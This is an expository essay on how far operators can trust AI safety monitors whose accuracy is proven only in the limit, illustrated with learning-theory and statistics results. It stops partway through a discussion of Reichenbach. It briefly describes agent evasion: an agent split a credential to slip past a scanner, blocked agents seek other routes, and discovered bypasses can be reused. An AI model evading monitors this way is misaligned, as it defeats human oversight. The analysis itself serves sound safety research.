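# Trusting safety monitors whose accuracy is guaranteed only in the limit

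## Safety monitors and the kinds of guarantee they can carry

A safety monitor is a procedure that takes some record of an AI system's activity (its input, output, written reasoning or internal state) and returns a verdict, "safe" or "alarm". Companies run monitors alongside AI agents, which carry out tasks by running commands, editing files and sending messages, because no person can check every step an agent takes. Most of these monitors are machine-learning models themselves. They make mistakes, so the operator (whoever runs the agent and the monitor) has to decide how far to rely on them.

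A mathematical proof is one possible reason to rely on a monitor. For some designs, theorists can prove that the monitor eventually becomes accurate as data, computation or training grows, but the proof gives no time by which this happens. Such a proof is called a limit guarantee. The question is whether it gives the operator any reason to believe the monitor's verdict today.

### What a monitor reads and what its verdict does

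Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a working monitor. Claude Code is a programming agent that by default required users to approve each command or file change, though they could instead confine it to a sandbox or switch the checks off. The monitor replaces the human approver. It reads the user's messages and the commands that the agent is about to run. Anthropic removes the agent's prose, so that it cannot influence the monitor to clear a bad command, and the output of tools, where an attacker might have planted instructions. Fixed rules clear low-risk actions, such as reading files. Everything else goes to a fast yes-or-no filter, and whatever the filter flags goes to a slower second pass that reasons before it answers. A blocked agent receives the reason and looks for another route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system stops and refers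 the decision to a person. The monitor's verdict can therefore let an action through, block it, or send it to a human. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on several subscription plans have started in this mode since August 2026.

Other monitors read more. The one described in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) follows an agent's whole sequence of actions and can pause the session, leaving the user to decide whether to continue. OpenAI built it after an agent split an access credential into two fragments and reassembled them later so that a scanner would not recognise it. A monitor that checks each action separately can approve every step of such a plan. The system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) screens exchanges with a classifier that uses little compute and sends the flagged ones to a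 more accurate classifier. It also uses linear probes, which are simple functions of the numbers a neural network computes on the way to its answer. Monitors may also read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) recommends this as one layer among several, on the grounds that every known method of oversight misses some misbehaviour.

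### Two error rates and a base rate

A monitor's miss rate is the share of harmful cases it classifies as safe, and its false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases on which it raises an alarm. Either rate alone is easy to bring to zero. A monitor that clears everything never raises a false alarm. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, point out that a monitor so strict that nothing passes without a warning makes the system safe but sacrifices its usefulness.

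What a verdict is worth also depends on the base rate, the share of all cases that are harmful. Take an agent that performs a million actions a day, of which one in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor with a miss rate of 1% and a false alarm rate of 1%. (This agent and this monitor will serve as the running example.) An average day looks like this:

| | Alarm | Safe | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful actions | 99 | 1 | 100 |
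| Harmless actions | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| All actions | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 10,098 alarms, 99 are real, slightly under 1%. The monitor cuts the risk that a cleared action is harmful a hundredfold, from one in 10,000 to about one in a million. But most of the operator's confidence in a "safe" verdict comes from the base rate, because someone who cleared every action unread would already be right 99.99% of the time. If one action in 100 were harmful, the same monitor would produce 9,900 real alarms and 9,900 false ones, and about one cleared action in 9,800 would be harmful.

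Real monitors can have quite different rates. In Anthropic's early tests, the full pipeline missed 17% of a small set of 52 dangerous actions and blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary ones. With those rates, the agent in the example would get 17 harmful actions a day past the monitor, and about 2% of alarms would be real. IT Brief Australia reports much rarer alarms at OpenAI, where a monitor run over tens of millions of internal coding sessions in five months produced about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many from deliberate tests. The false alarm rate at that severity was therefore at most about one in 10,000. The alert count doesn't limit how high the miss rate could be, because nobody has counted the harmful sessions that the monitor cleared.

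Applying such rates from one day to the next requires an assumption, usually that the cases are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is drawn independently from the same fixed distribution.

### Four guarantees

A "world" is a complete way things might be, including which actions are harmful, how often each kind comes up, and what the monitor sees of them. The operator does not know which world is actual, so a useful guarantee covers every world its assumptions allow. Let $e_t$ be the monitor's miss rate at time $t$, $\varepsilon$ a miss rate the operator would accept, and $\delta$ a small probability that the guarantee fails.

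| Guarantee | Form |
|---|---|
| Limit guarantee | For every world there is a time $T$ such that $e_t \le \varepsilon$ whenever $t \ge T$ |
| Uniform guarantee | There is a time $T$ such that, in every world, $e_t \le \varepsilon$ whenever $t \ge T$ |
| Finite-sample bound | In every world, after a stated number $n$ of observations, $e_n \le \varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ |
| Anytime bound | In every world, with probability at least $1-\delta$, $e_n \le \varepsilon_n$ for every $n$ at once |

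The limit guarantee and the uniform guarantee differ only in the order of "for every world" and "there is a time". When the world comes first, $T$ may depend on it. With finitely many worlds the distinction would hardly matter, since the longest $T$ would serve for all of them; with infinitely many there may be no longest. (In statistical settings the error at each time is usually an expected value over the random data, which leaves the order of the quantifiers as it is.)

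An example from learning theory, used for a related purpose in *A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020), illustrates the difference. Suppose a monitor chooses among 1,000 candidate rules, one of which is exactly right, and keeps any rule that fits all the labelled examples so far. A rule that errs on a share $\eta$ of cases fits all of $n$ i.i.d. examples with probability $(1-\eta)^n$. If $\eta$ is the error rate of the most accurate wrong rule, the chance that any wrong rule remains is at most $1000(1-\eta)^n$. If that rule errs in one case in ten, 110 examples bring the chance below 1%. If it errs in one case in a billion, it takes about 11.5 billion examples, more than thirty years of the agent's work. The operator cannot know the error rate in advance, so she is guaranteed exact correctness in the limit but has no deadline that holds whatever the rate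 is.

But a rule that errs once in a billion cases is nearly as good as the right one. An operator who requires only an error rate below 1% can have a finite-sample bound instead of a limit guarantee. In every world, 1,146 examples are enough to meet that requirement with 99% probability.

Error in this theory pools misses and false alarms, which is a problem for monitors in particular. In the running example, a monitor that calls every action safe has a miss rate of 100%, but its error is only 0.01%, a hundred times lower than the 1% error of the monitor in the table. A proof about pooled error must therefore be much more precise before it constrains misses at all.

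Loosening the demand does not always work either. Bousquet and colleagues explain that when the class of candidate rules is rich enough, the worst-case error over all worlds stays away from zero however many examples the learner gets, although some learner still converges in each individual world. *On Learnability, Complexity and Stability* (2013) links uniform learnability to the existence of a known type of bound on the number of observations needed. It also recalls the classical "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no method has such a bound when the class of rules is unrestricted. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) explains that this theorem does not contradict the proofs of convergence, because it concerns a finite sample and they concern the limit.

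### What the operator can say on day 30

On day 30 of the running example the agent has performed thirty million actions, about 3,000 of them harmful.

A limit guarantee means that from some day onwards the miss rate stays below a threshold such as 1%. That day, the settling time, may be day 12 or day 12,000, and there may be no sign that it has arrived. The guarantee does not constrain the first thirty days. Replacing every verdict in that period with "safe" would not invalidate the proof, because convergence depends only on what happens from some point on.

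A uniform guarantee helps if the proof gives a value for $T$. If $T$ is twenty days, then on day 30 the operator can say that the miss rate is below 1%, whichever world she is in. If the proof shows only that some common $T$ exists, she can conclude no more about the miss rate on day 30 than she could with a limit guarantee.

For a finite-sample bound, suppose that investigators have found all 3,000 harmful actions (a generous assumption, since missed ones are hard to find), that the monitor missed 30 of them, that nobody has changed the monitor in the meantime, and that the cases are i.i.d. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages, then puts the true miss rate within 2.5 percentage points of the observed 1%, with 95% confidence. The operator can claim a miss rate of at most 3.5%, but only if she chose in advance to look on day 30. If she checks every morning and reports on the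 first day the result looks good, the chance of a wrong claim rises above 5%.

An anytime bound removes that restriction. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, give intervals that cover the true value at all times at once with probability $1-\alpha$. One simple case covers observations whose random spread is no worse than that of a standard bell curve. Misses and catches, scored as 1 and 0, spread at most half as widely, so half the width is enough for them. If $\hat{m}_t$ is the share that the monitor missed among the first $t$ harmful actions, the interval for the true miss rate is then

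$$\hat{m}_t \pm 0.85\, t^{-1/2}\sqrt{0.72\ln(10.4/\alpha) + \ln\ln(2t)}.$$ With $t = 3{,}000$ and $\alpha = 0.05$ the half-width comes to 3.8 points, so the operator can say "at most 4.8%" on day 30. She could have made the corresponding claim on every earlier day too, and may stop whenever she likes. The price is an interval about half as wide again as the fixed-day one. Both intervals are crude for a rate this close to zero, and sharper methods narrow them; how many harmful cases a test needs is a separate matter.

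If the monitor keeps learning, Howard and colleagues' interval covers its average miss rate over past cases, and today's rate may be better or worse. A method called a confidence sequence may also lack a finite-sample guarantee. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) distinguishes confidence sequences that are valid at every finite sample size from "asymptotic" ones, which are also designed to be checked at any time but rely on approximations that become good only as the sample grows. An operator who uses an asymptotic sequence is therefore relying partly on a guarantee that holds only in the limit.

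### What grows, and what converges

"Time" in a limit guarantee can mean data, computation or training, and one can increase without the others. In the theory of Bousquet and colleagues, it means the number of labelled examples. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), it means computation. With enough computation, an AI predictor approaches the Bayesian posterior on a fixed body of data, which is the set of probabilities that its starting assumptions and those data jointly support. Longer operation brings the predictor closer to that posterior only if the time is used for this computation. Even the exact posterior may rest on thin data, so the safety argument needs a second premise, that a guardrail working from the exact posterior would be safe enough.

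*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) presents an argument that an AI research agent would not sabotage its developer's work. The developer trains the agent to be honest through debates, in which a second AI system points out flaws in the agent's outputs, and continues this training during use. The argument is about the agent's honesty rather than a monitor's accuracy, but it raises the same difficulty about time. Hilton (2025), in *UK AISI Alignment Team*, describes the approach of the UK AI Security Institute's group as combining theory about training equilibria, which are states that further training would leave unchanged, with evidence about the results of training. The evidence is needed to tell whether an actual training run has come near the equilibrium that the theory describes.

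It also matters whether the monitor converges on one correct verdict or on a low error rate. An operator may ask it the same question each day as evidence comes in, such as whether this version of the agent contains a backdoor (a hidden trigger that switches on harmful behaviour). The verdict may flip several times, and it has settled once it is correct and never flips again. A monitor that classifies a stream of new cases has settled once its error rate stays below the chosen level, even though it still makes individual mistakes. The monitor in the running example could have settled at a miss rate of 1% long ago and would still clear about one harmful action a day.

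Bensalem and colleagues distinguish a claim about the current input from a claim about all possible next inputs, and recommend the narrower claim where failures of different components may be correlated. There is reason to expect similar correlation with agents, because an agent that has found a way past a scanner, as one at OpenAI did, can use it again. An average over past cases then understates the risk of the next one.

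*CENTRY* (2026), a mathematical framework for estimating and regulating AI risk, explicitly warns that neither better prediction nor convergence of a policy's parameters implies a bound on dangerous misses. To derive such a bound, its theory would need further assumptions that tie the policy's behaviour to the true risk. A bridging premise is an assumption of this kind for a monitor, linking its eventual accuracy to its accuracy now. It remains open whether a limit guarantee gives any support to the monitor's current verdict without a bridging premise, and how much of the support comes from the guarantee itself when there is one.

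## How long convergence takes and whether anyone can tell

One of the simplest models of a limit guarantee comes from E. Mark Gold, who asked in the 1960s what it takes to learn a grammar from examples. His learner receives the sentences of an unknown language one at a time and guesses the language after each one. It identifies the language in the limit if it makes only finitely many wrong guesses and then gives the right one forever. Gold did not require the learner to announce when it had made its last wrong guess.

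A monitor that tries to work out what an agent does can take the learner's place. Suppose the agent's repertoire, meaning all the kinds of action it will ever take, is finite. Each day the monitor guesses that the repertoire is exactly the kinds it has seen so far. Once the agent has shown its last new kind of action, the guess is right and stays right. But an agent may show forty kinds in its first week and the forty-first in its third year. In between, the guess is wrong, and the record looks just like that of an agent with only forty kinds.

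Even convergence in the limit is not always possible. Suppose the agent's repertoire may be any finite set of actions or an infinite list of them, numbered from 1. Gold showed that no learner succeeds on all of these possibilities. The agent repeats action 1 until the learner guesses that it does nothing else. (The learner must guess this at some point, or it would fail on an agent that really does nothing else.) The agent then alternates between actions 1 and 2 until the learner guesses that these are all, adds action 3, and continues in the same way. The infinite record that results contains every action on the list, but the learner has guessed a finite set infinitely often, so it never settles on the correct answer. *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) recalls that no learner in this model can identify all the regular languages either, which are those that a machine with a fixed finite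 memory can recognise. Gold's learner does better if it also receives examples of what does not belong to the language, but for an agent those would be actions it will never take, which do not appear in any log.

Operators ask whether a repaired agent has stopped doing X for good, and the same back-and-forth shows that no monitor can be guaranteed to get this right, even in the limit, without some assumption about how the agent behaves. Suppose the agent avoids X until the monitor outputs "stopped", does X once, and then repeats the cycle. If the cycle continues forever, the monitor is wrong infinitely often, because X keeps coming back. If the monitor at some point never outputs "stopped" again, it is wrong from then on, because the agent never does X again.

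### "Never", until it happens

Finite identification is a stricter standard, under which the learner waits, guesses once and is right. Baccini, Christoff and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Afraid of Minimal Revision?*, recall the condition for it. Each possible world must have a finite set of observations that can all be made in that world but not all in any other, so that a learner who has made them can stop. They also give an example that fails this condition, in which $p$ and $q$ can be observed in world $s$ but only $q$ in world $t$. A learner that assumes $t$ until it observes $p$ identifies either world in the limit. But if the world is $t$, the learner can never rule out $s$, because everything observable in $t$ is also observable in $s$.

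If $p$ means "the agent does X", where X is deleting a company's backups, this learner becomes a monitor. It returns "this agent will never do X" until the agent does X, and from then on returns "this agent does X". Whatever the agent is like, the verdict is eventually correct on every run and changes at most once. Few learning algorithms have such a strong limit guarantee, and this one needs no training data and no assumption that cases are i.i.d., only a log in which X is recognisable.

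The monitor is useless as a warning system because it raises the alarm only after X has happened, when the backups are already gone. On day 30, "never" means only that X does not appear in the first thirty days of the log. An operator who assumes that future days will resemble past ones can learn something from thirty million actions without X, but she could learn it from the log alone. If a thousand agents each have such a monitor, and each agent that deletes backups does so once, the monitors miss every deletion even though the guarantee holds for all of them.

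Another monitor for the same question returns "this agent will do X some day" for the first hundred million actions, switches to "never" if X has not occurred by then, and switches back if X occurs later. It is also right in the limit on every run, and it changes its verdict at most twice. On day 30, after thirty million actions without X, the two monitors contradict each other but have the same guarantee, so the guarantee gives the operator no reason to prefer one verdict over the other.

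### Cover's test

Both monitors watch for a single visible event. Random data pose a different difficulty, and Cover (1973), in *On Determining the Irrationality of the Mean of a Random Variable*, worked out an extreme case. Someone tosses a coin with an unknown probability $p$ of heads and wants to know whether $p$ is rational (a ratio of two whole numbers) or irrational. Cover constructed a test that, with probability one, makes only finitely many mistakes, even though finite data seem to have no bearing on the question. The observed share of heads is always rational, and any interval around it contains infinitely many numbers of both kinds.

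The test needs a fixed list of all the rational numbers from 0 to 1. It revises its verdict only at certain times, which become rarer and rarer. At the $j$-th of these times, after $n$ tosses, it does the following:

1. It computes the average $\bar{x}_n$ of the results so far and their variance $s_n^2$.
2. It forms an interval around the average with half-width $\delta_n = (1+\alpha)\sqrt{2 s_n^2 \ln\ln n / n}$, where $\alpha$ is a small positive constant.
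3. It finds the first rational number on the list that lies in the interval.
4. If that number stands at place $j$ or earlier, the verdict is that $p$ equals it. If it stands further down, the verdict is "irrational".

Suppose $p$ is rational and is 18th in the list. The law of the iterated logarithm, a theorem about how far averages stray, ensures that the interval contains $p$ at all but finitely many times. As the interval shrinks, it eventually excludes the 17 earlier numbers permanently. Once the threshold $j$ has also passed 18, the test returns the right number every time.

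If $p$ is irrational, every rational number eventually drops out of the interval, so the first one left is further and further down the list. The threshold also rises, and the test is right only when that number's position on the list exceeds it. The revisions therefore have to be rare. The numbers within $\delta$ of one of the first $k$ entries have a total length of at most $2k\delta$, and Cover spaces the revisions so that these lengths have a finite sum. As a result, the test gives only finitely many wrong verdicts for every irrational $p$ outside a set of total length zero. The guarantee does not apply to the values in that set, which lie unusually close to early entries on the list.

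Revisions after $j^5$ tosses are rare enough for the guarantee to hold, but they can delay the correct answer for a long time. In the list that Cover uses, 1/7 is at place 18, so on this schedule the test cannot return 1/7 before $18^5$ tosses, about 1.9 million, however clear the data. It cannot return a number at place 1,000 before $10^{15}$ tosses.

Cover also tried a version of the test that receives a number's digits one at a time. After the first digit, it was wrong about all three of his examples. It classified e/10 and π/10 as rational and 1/7 as irrational. After five digits it was still wrong about π/10, and after nine it was right about all three. But a number that begins 0.271828182 may be e/10 or the fraction 271,828,182/1,000,000,000, and if it is the fraction, the test will need more digits to correct its verdict of "irrational".

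Cover wrote that we will "never have the luxury of knowing" when we have made our last mistake, and he blamed the problem rather than the test. A short calculation supports him. If two coins have probabilities $p$ and $p'$ of heads, the probability of any event in $n$ tosses differs between them by at most $n|p-p'|$. Suppose $p$ is 1/2, $p'$ is an irrational number within $10^{-8}$ of it, and $n$ is a million, so the difference is at most 1%. A test of rationality that correctly classifies 1/2 with 95% probability after a million tosses must then misclassify $p'$ with at least 94% probability. The same argument works for any number of tosses if $p'$ is close enough to 1/2. So although rationality can be tested with a guarantee in the limit, no test can have a useful finite-sample bound that covers every $p$.

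This kind of convergence also doesn't require much memory. *A Finite Memory Test of the Irrationality of the Parameter* (1975) gives a test with eight memory states and a rule that varies over time, and it too makes only finitely many mistakes. Kulkarni and Zeitouni (1990) simplified Cover's construction and extended it to some uncountable sets of numbers.

Cover wanted people to act on the current verdict. He imagined a physicist who uses the best law available while research continues, and he offered a rule of thumb: accept a formula for a physical constant if $i\delta$ is much smaller than 1, where $i$ is the formula's place on a list of candidates and $\delta$ is the measurement error. In 1971 Armand Wyler had proposed a formula for the fine-structure constant, which governs the strength of electromagnetism, and it agreed with experiment to one part in a million. Cover rejected it because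 he judged that a list drawn up without knowing the measured value would not reach Wyler's formula before about the millionth place, and a match that close is no surprise in a million tries. This rule works at a finite time, but it rests on a count of possible coincidences and the assumption that a constant without a simple formula could lie anywhere, and doesn't use the convergence proof.

### Which questions have a test of this kind

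Leshem (2026), in *Computability Limits of Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, studies which questions a computer program can answer with Cover's method. Suppose the question is whether the mean belongs to a set $A$ of rational numbers. Leshem proves that a program can answer it with finitely many errors, for every rational mean, exactly when membership in $A$ is "limit computable". This means that some program, given a number's place on the list, produces a sequence of yes-or-no answers that changes only finitely often and settles on the correct one.

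One half of the proof combines Cover's test, which finds the mean's place on the list, with the limit program, which runs for $n$ steps on whatever place Cover's test currently gives. Once the place stops changing, the program's answers eventually settle too. For the other half, Leshem assumes a test exists and feeds it the same rational number repeatedly, like a measurement without noise. The test's verdicts eventually settle on the truth, so membership in $A$ must be limit computable.

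In his example, all computer programs are numbered, and $A$ contains the rational at place $i$ if program $i$ eventually halts. No program can decide in general whether another will halt, but a limit program can answer "no" until program $i$ halts, just as the backup monitor answers "never". The combined test therefore converges, though only after Cover's test settles and, in some cases, a program halts. If the question is instead whether program $i$ halts on every input, the property is no longer limit computable, and by Leshem's theorem no computable test makes only finitely many errors.

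So the boundary is sharp, but it separates questions that have an eventually correct procedure from questions that have none. Knowing that such a procedure exists doesn't tell us when it will become correct. Leshem notes that it need not provide a certified stopping time, after which its verdict is guaranteed not to change.

### Waiting for computation

A monitor that already has all the data may still need more time to compute. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them the longer it computes. These statements can be about a program's output, so in principle such an algorithm could monitor an agent whose code is known. Before anyone runs the code, it could estimate the probability that the code returns a permitted output on a given input.

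The construction resembles a stock market. Each statement has a share that is worth one dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and the share's current price is the statement's probability. Garrabrant and colleagues require prices that no trader can exploit. A trader is any strategy whose computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of days, and it exploits the prices if it makes unlimited profit at limited risk.

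Suppose the statements "on input 1 the code returns a permitted output", "on input 2 the code returns a permitted output" and so on are all provable, but the proofs become so long that the $n$-th may take far more than $n$ days to find. The algorithm's probability for the $n$-th statement on day $n$ still approaches 1 as $n$ grows. This probability acts as the price of a share that pays one dollar if the statement is proved. If the price kept falling below, say, 95 cents, a trader could buy a share each time, wait for the proof, make at least five cents and repeat this for ever.

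Garrabrant and colleagues call this learning "in a timely manner", and their definition is worth spelling out. If $\mathbb{P}_n(\phi_n)$ is the probability that the algorithm gives to statement $\phi_n$ on day $n$, then for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there must be a day $N$ such that

$$|\mathbb{P}_n(\phi_n) - 1| < \varepsilon \quad \text{for all } n > N.$$

"Logical Induction" calls its algorithm "timely" because from some day $N$ onwards it is ahead of the slow search for proofs. The paper points out that nothing limits the size of $N$, so that day may come long after the agent has stopped running. It also proves that anyone may change the prices on a finite number of days and the market will still satisfy the logical induction criterion, so the first 12,000 days of prices could be nonsense.

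In Cover's problem the settling time was out of reach because the coin's probability was unknown. In this one the code and all its inputs may be known completely, and the settling time is still out of reach, for a different reason. Suppose a program $f$ could compute, for any provable statement $\phi$ and any $\varepsilon$, a day after which the price of $\phi$ always exceeds $1-\varepsilon$. One could then decide whether an arbitrary statement $\phi$ is provable, by running two searches side by side:

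- a search for a proof of $\phi$;
- a search for a whole number $b$ and a day later than $f(\phi, 1/b)$ on which the price is $1-1/b$ or lower.

If $\phi$ is provable, the search for a proof succeeds and the search through prices cannot. If $\phi$ is not provable, its price converges to a value below 1, as Garrabrant and colleagues prove separately, so the search through prices succeeds. One of the searches therefore always ends and shows whether $\phi$ is provable. But no program can decide provability in a theory rich enough to describe computation, so $f$ cannot exist. Each statement has some correct number of days, but there is no general method for finding it. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical, partly because its convergence bounds are poor.

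### Every distribution, at no particular speed

Most monitors learn from labelled examples. Charles Stone proved in 1977 that certain simple rules for learning this way are universally consistent, meaning that as the number of examples $n$ grows, their expected error approaches the lowest error any rule could achieve, whatever distribution the i.i.d. examples come from. One such rule describes each action by a fixed set of numbers, finds the $k$ most similar past actions and adopts their majority label. The guarantee holds if $k$ grows with $n$ but more slowly than $n$, for example as $\sqrt{n}$.

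Luc Devroye showed in 1982 that for any learning rule and any rate of improvement, however slow, there is a distribution on which the rule improves more slowly. A guarantee that covers every distribution therefore can't include a rate of convergence.

Suppose an agent can meet a million equally likely situations, each independently made harmful or harmless by a fair coin toss. A monitor memorises the label of every situation it has seen and guesses on the others. Eventually it will have seen them all and will make no errors. After $n$ examples, the expected share of situations it has not seen is $(1-10^{-6})^n$, and it misjudges half of those on average.

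| Labelled examples | Situations not yet seen | Expected error |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10,000 | 99.0% | 49.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 36.8% | 18.4% |
| 3,900,000 | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| 6,200,000 | 0.2% | 0.1% |

After 10,000 examples, the monitor is barely more accurate than a coin flip. A cleverer rule would not help, because the labels in those examples carry no information about the other situations' labels. With a billion situations instead of a million, the expected error after 10,000 examples is 49.9995%, though the proof of convergence holds in both cases.

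Devroye showed that with infinitely many situations, one can distribute the probability among them so that the unseen share shrinks as slowly as one likes, and then choose labels that keep the error high at every stage. Suppose the error never falls below $1/\log_2 n$ once the number of examples $n$ reaches about a million. It can be down to 5% after about a million examples, which is one day's work in the running example if someone labels every action. Reaching 2.5% takes at least $2^{40}$ examples, or about three thousand years. An operator who knows Stone's theorem but nothing else about her agent cannot rule this out. She can measure the error on fresh labelled cases, but then she is relying on the measurement instead of the theorem.

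### A bound with a number in it

In his course notes *Language Identification in the Limit*, Shafer (2021) presents the limitations of Gold's definition as a motive for "probably approximately correct" learning, which Leslie Valiant proposed in the 1980s. Valiant's definition requires a finite-sample bound.

The simplest one extends the earlier calculation for 1,000 candidate rules to any finite set $H$ that contains the right one. If the learner picks any rule that fits all $n$ i.i.d. examples, the probability that its error exceeds $\varepsilon$ is at most $|H|(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which is no more than $|H|e^{-\varepsilon n}$. To bring this down to $\delta$ it is enough that

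$$n \ge \frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

Suppose a monitor works from twenty warning signs, such as "reads a credential" or "deletes a file outside the project", and raises an alarm if an action shows any of the signs on a chosen sublist. There are $2^{20}$ sublists, slightly over a million. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is about 16,860 examples. The agent in the running example produces that many actions in less than half an hour. With forty signs, there would be about a trillion sublists, but the bound would rise only to about 30,700. With twenty signs but no sublist that is exactly right, Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound of about 8.8 million examples to ensure, with the same 95% confidence, that every sublist's observed error is within 0.1 percentage points of its true error.

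This deadline holds in every world that the assumptions allow, as long as new cases come from the same distribution as the examples, but it is much less useful for safety than it looks. In the running example, a monitor that clears every action has an error of 0.01%, a tenth of the 0.1% that the bound allows. That monitor is one of the candidates, the empty sublist. A sample of 16,860 actions contains fewer than two harmful ones on average, and with a probability of about 18.5% it contains none. In that case the empty sublist fits the data perfectly and the learner may choose it, which would put into service a monitor that misses every harmful action and still satisfies the bound.

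For the bound to constrain misses, the operator has to set a much smaller $\varepsilon$. If the monitor misses 1% of harmful actions, those misses make up one in a million of all actions. Setting $\varepsilon$ to one in a million requires about 16.9 million labelled examples, or seventeen days of the agent's work with every action checked. She can also apply the argument to harmful actions alone, with $\varepsilon = 0.01$. She then needs only about 1,690 examples, but collecting them takes the same seventeen days because the agent produces about a hundred harmful actions a day. Deliberately constructed examples would be quicker to collect, but the bound would then apply to actions like the constructed ones.

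### Fast rates without dates

Between the finite-class bound and Devroye's theorem lies a theory of how quickly error falls in each separate world. Bousquet and colleagues assume that some rule in a class is right and measure the speed of learning by a function $R$. A class is learnable at rate $R$ if there is a learner such that, in every world,

$$\text{expected error after } n \text{ examples} \le C\,R(cn),$$

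where the constants $C$ and $c$ do not depend on $n$ but may depend on the world. They prove that, apart from trivial cases, every class has one of three optimal speeds. Error falls exponentially, like $e^{-n}$, or in proportion to $1/n$, or learning succeeds but can be arbitrarily slow. Finite classes are exponential. The class of all possible labellings of an infinite set of situations is arbitrarily slow.

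Knowing that a monitor's error falls exponentially doesn't tell the operator when the monitor will be accurate, because the constants depend on the unknown world. Suppose an agent can use infinitely many tools, where tool number $k$ has $k$ settings, and all harm comes from certain settings of one tool. The operator doesn't know which tool or which settings. A monitor can clear everything until it sees a harmful action, which identifies the tool, and then memorise that tool's settings. In each world its error falls exponentially, the fastest of the three speeds. But the tool may be number one million, with all its settings equally likely to be used and each one harmful or harmless as if by coin toss. Then, as with the table above, the error is about $\tfrac{1}{2}e^{-n/1{,}000{,}000}$, so the constant $c$ is one in a million, and after 10,000 examples the monitor is still wrong 49.5% of the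 time. If the tool were number one billion, reducing the error by a factor of ten would take 2.3 billion examples, or more than six years of the agent's work.

An operator who knew that no tool has more than a million settings could put a date on convergence. Every numerical bound in this section depends on knowledge of that sort, and sometimes such knowledge makes waiting unnecessary. Suppose that every action has a risk score and that some unknown cut-off separates harmful actions from harmless ones exactly. The error in learning the cut-off generally shrinks like $1/n$ in the number $n$ of labelled actions, which is slower than exponential. But suppose a monitor raises an alarm whenever a score is higher than that of every harmless action seen so far. It never misses a harmful action, even on the first day, because every harmful action scores above all the harmless ones. It raises a false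 alarm only when a harmless action scores higher than all the earlier harmless ones. With i.i.d. data and no ties, the probability of this is at most $1/(n+1)$, or about one in a million actions after a day of labelled work. The absence of misses follows from the premise that a single cut-off exists, and would hold even if the monitor learned nothing more. If the agent finds a harmful action with a low score, the premise is false, and the monitor may clear that action.

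## Whether eventual accuracy justifies belief in a present verdict

Suppose a monitor answers a standing question, such as whether this version of the agent contains a backdoor, and on day 30 its verdict is "safe". An operator who knows that the monitor has a limit guarantee might reason like this:

1. In every world we allow, the monitor's verdict becomes correct at some time and stays correct.
2. If a monitor has this property, its present verdict is probably true.
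3. So the verdict "safe" is probably true.

The proof of convergence supplies premise 1, and the conclusion follows if premise 2 is true as well. But premise 2 is false.

If we take any monitor with a limit guarantee and reverse only its verdict on day 30, the altered monitor has the same guarantee, because changing one verdict doesn't affect whether the verdicts are all correct from some day onwards. If premise 2 were true, both monitors' verdicts on day 30 would probably be true. But one is "safe" and the other is "alarm", and contradictory statements cannot both have a probability above one half. The same argument works if we reverse the verdicts on all of the first 10,000 days. The two monitors for deleted backups were such a pair, and finite alteration produces a rival like this for every convergent monitor and every day.

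There is good reason to build the original monitor rather than the altered one, which works out the same verdict from thirty days of evidence and then reverses it for no reason. But that reason is a belief that the original handles thirty days of evidence sensibly, which an operator could hold without any proof about the limit. Convergence gives no reason to prefer the original, since both monitors converge. The altered monitor is also not so far from real ones. Early in training, a neural network's verdicts depend largely on its random starting values, and a proof about the end of training covers that network too.

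So convergence alone favours no present verdict over its opposite. The verdict may still be well supported by something else.

### Two problems called the short run

Philosophers use the name "the short run" for two different problems, and an answer to one can be mistaken for an answer to the other. Salmon's *The Short Run* (1955) starts from an example by Charles Peirce. A man must draw one card from one of two packs. One pack has twenty-five red cards and one black card, and the other has twenty-five black cards and one red card. A red card brings him eternal happiness, and a black card brings him eternal misery. Peirce thought it would be folly not to choose the mostly red pack, but he also held that probability belongs to inferences that can be repeated indefinitely. Since the man draws only once, the problem is to explain why the proportions should matter to him.

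An operator who knows for certain that her monitor misses 1% of harmful actions in the long run faces Peirce's problem when she asks what that rate has to do with the next action. The problem is not pressing if she clears a million actions a day, since she can treat each as part of a long series. The problem matters more when a single miss could destroy the only copy of a company's data.

But the man in the example knows what is in the packs. An operator with a limit guarantee is more like someone who has seen a few cards from an unknown pack and has a rule for estimating its composition that would eventually be right. *The Predictive Inference* (Salmon 1957) distinguishes two rules needed to predict a finite sample, one for finding long-run probabilities and one for applying them to the short run. Salmon's earlier paper had tried to justify only the rule for applying them, assuming the probabilities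 were already known. Premise 2 concerns finding them, so even a complete solution to Peirce's problem would not give the operator a reason to believe her monitor's estimate on day 30.

### Reichenbach's vindication of induction

Hans Reichenbach made the best-known attempt to justify induction by appeal to convergence, in response to David Hume. Hume had argued that any inference from observed cases to unobserved ones assumes that they resemble each other, and that neither pure reason nor experience can establish this without circularity. Reichenbach accepted that nobody can show induction to be reliable, but tried to show that it is the best method available.

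His method was the "straight rule", which takes the frequency observed so far as the long-run frequency. If 800 of 1,000 people who ate a certain mushroom died, the rule's estimate is 80%. The long-run frequency is $p$ if, for every $\varepsilon > 0$, the observed frequency eventually comes within $\varepsilon$ of $p$ and stays there. Briesen, in *In Defence of Science*, sets out the argument in these steps:

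- Either the world is uniform, so that such limits exist, or it is not.
- If the limits exist, the straight rule finds them in the long run.
- If they do not exist, no method of prediction succeeds, inductive or otherwise.
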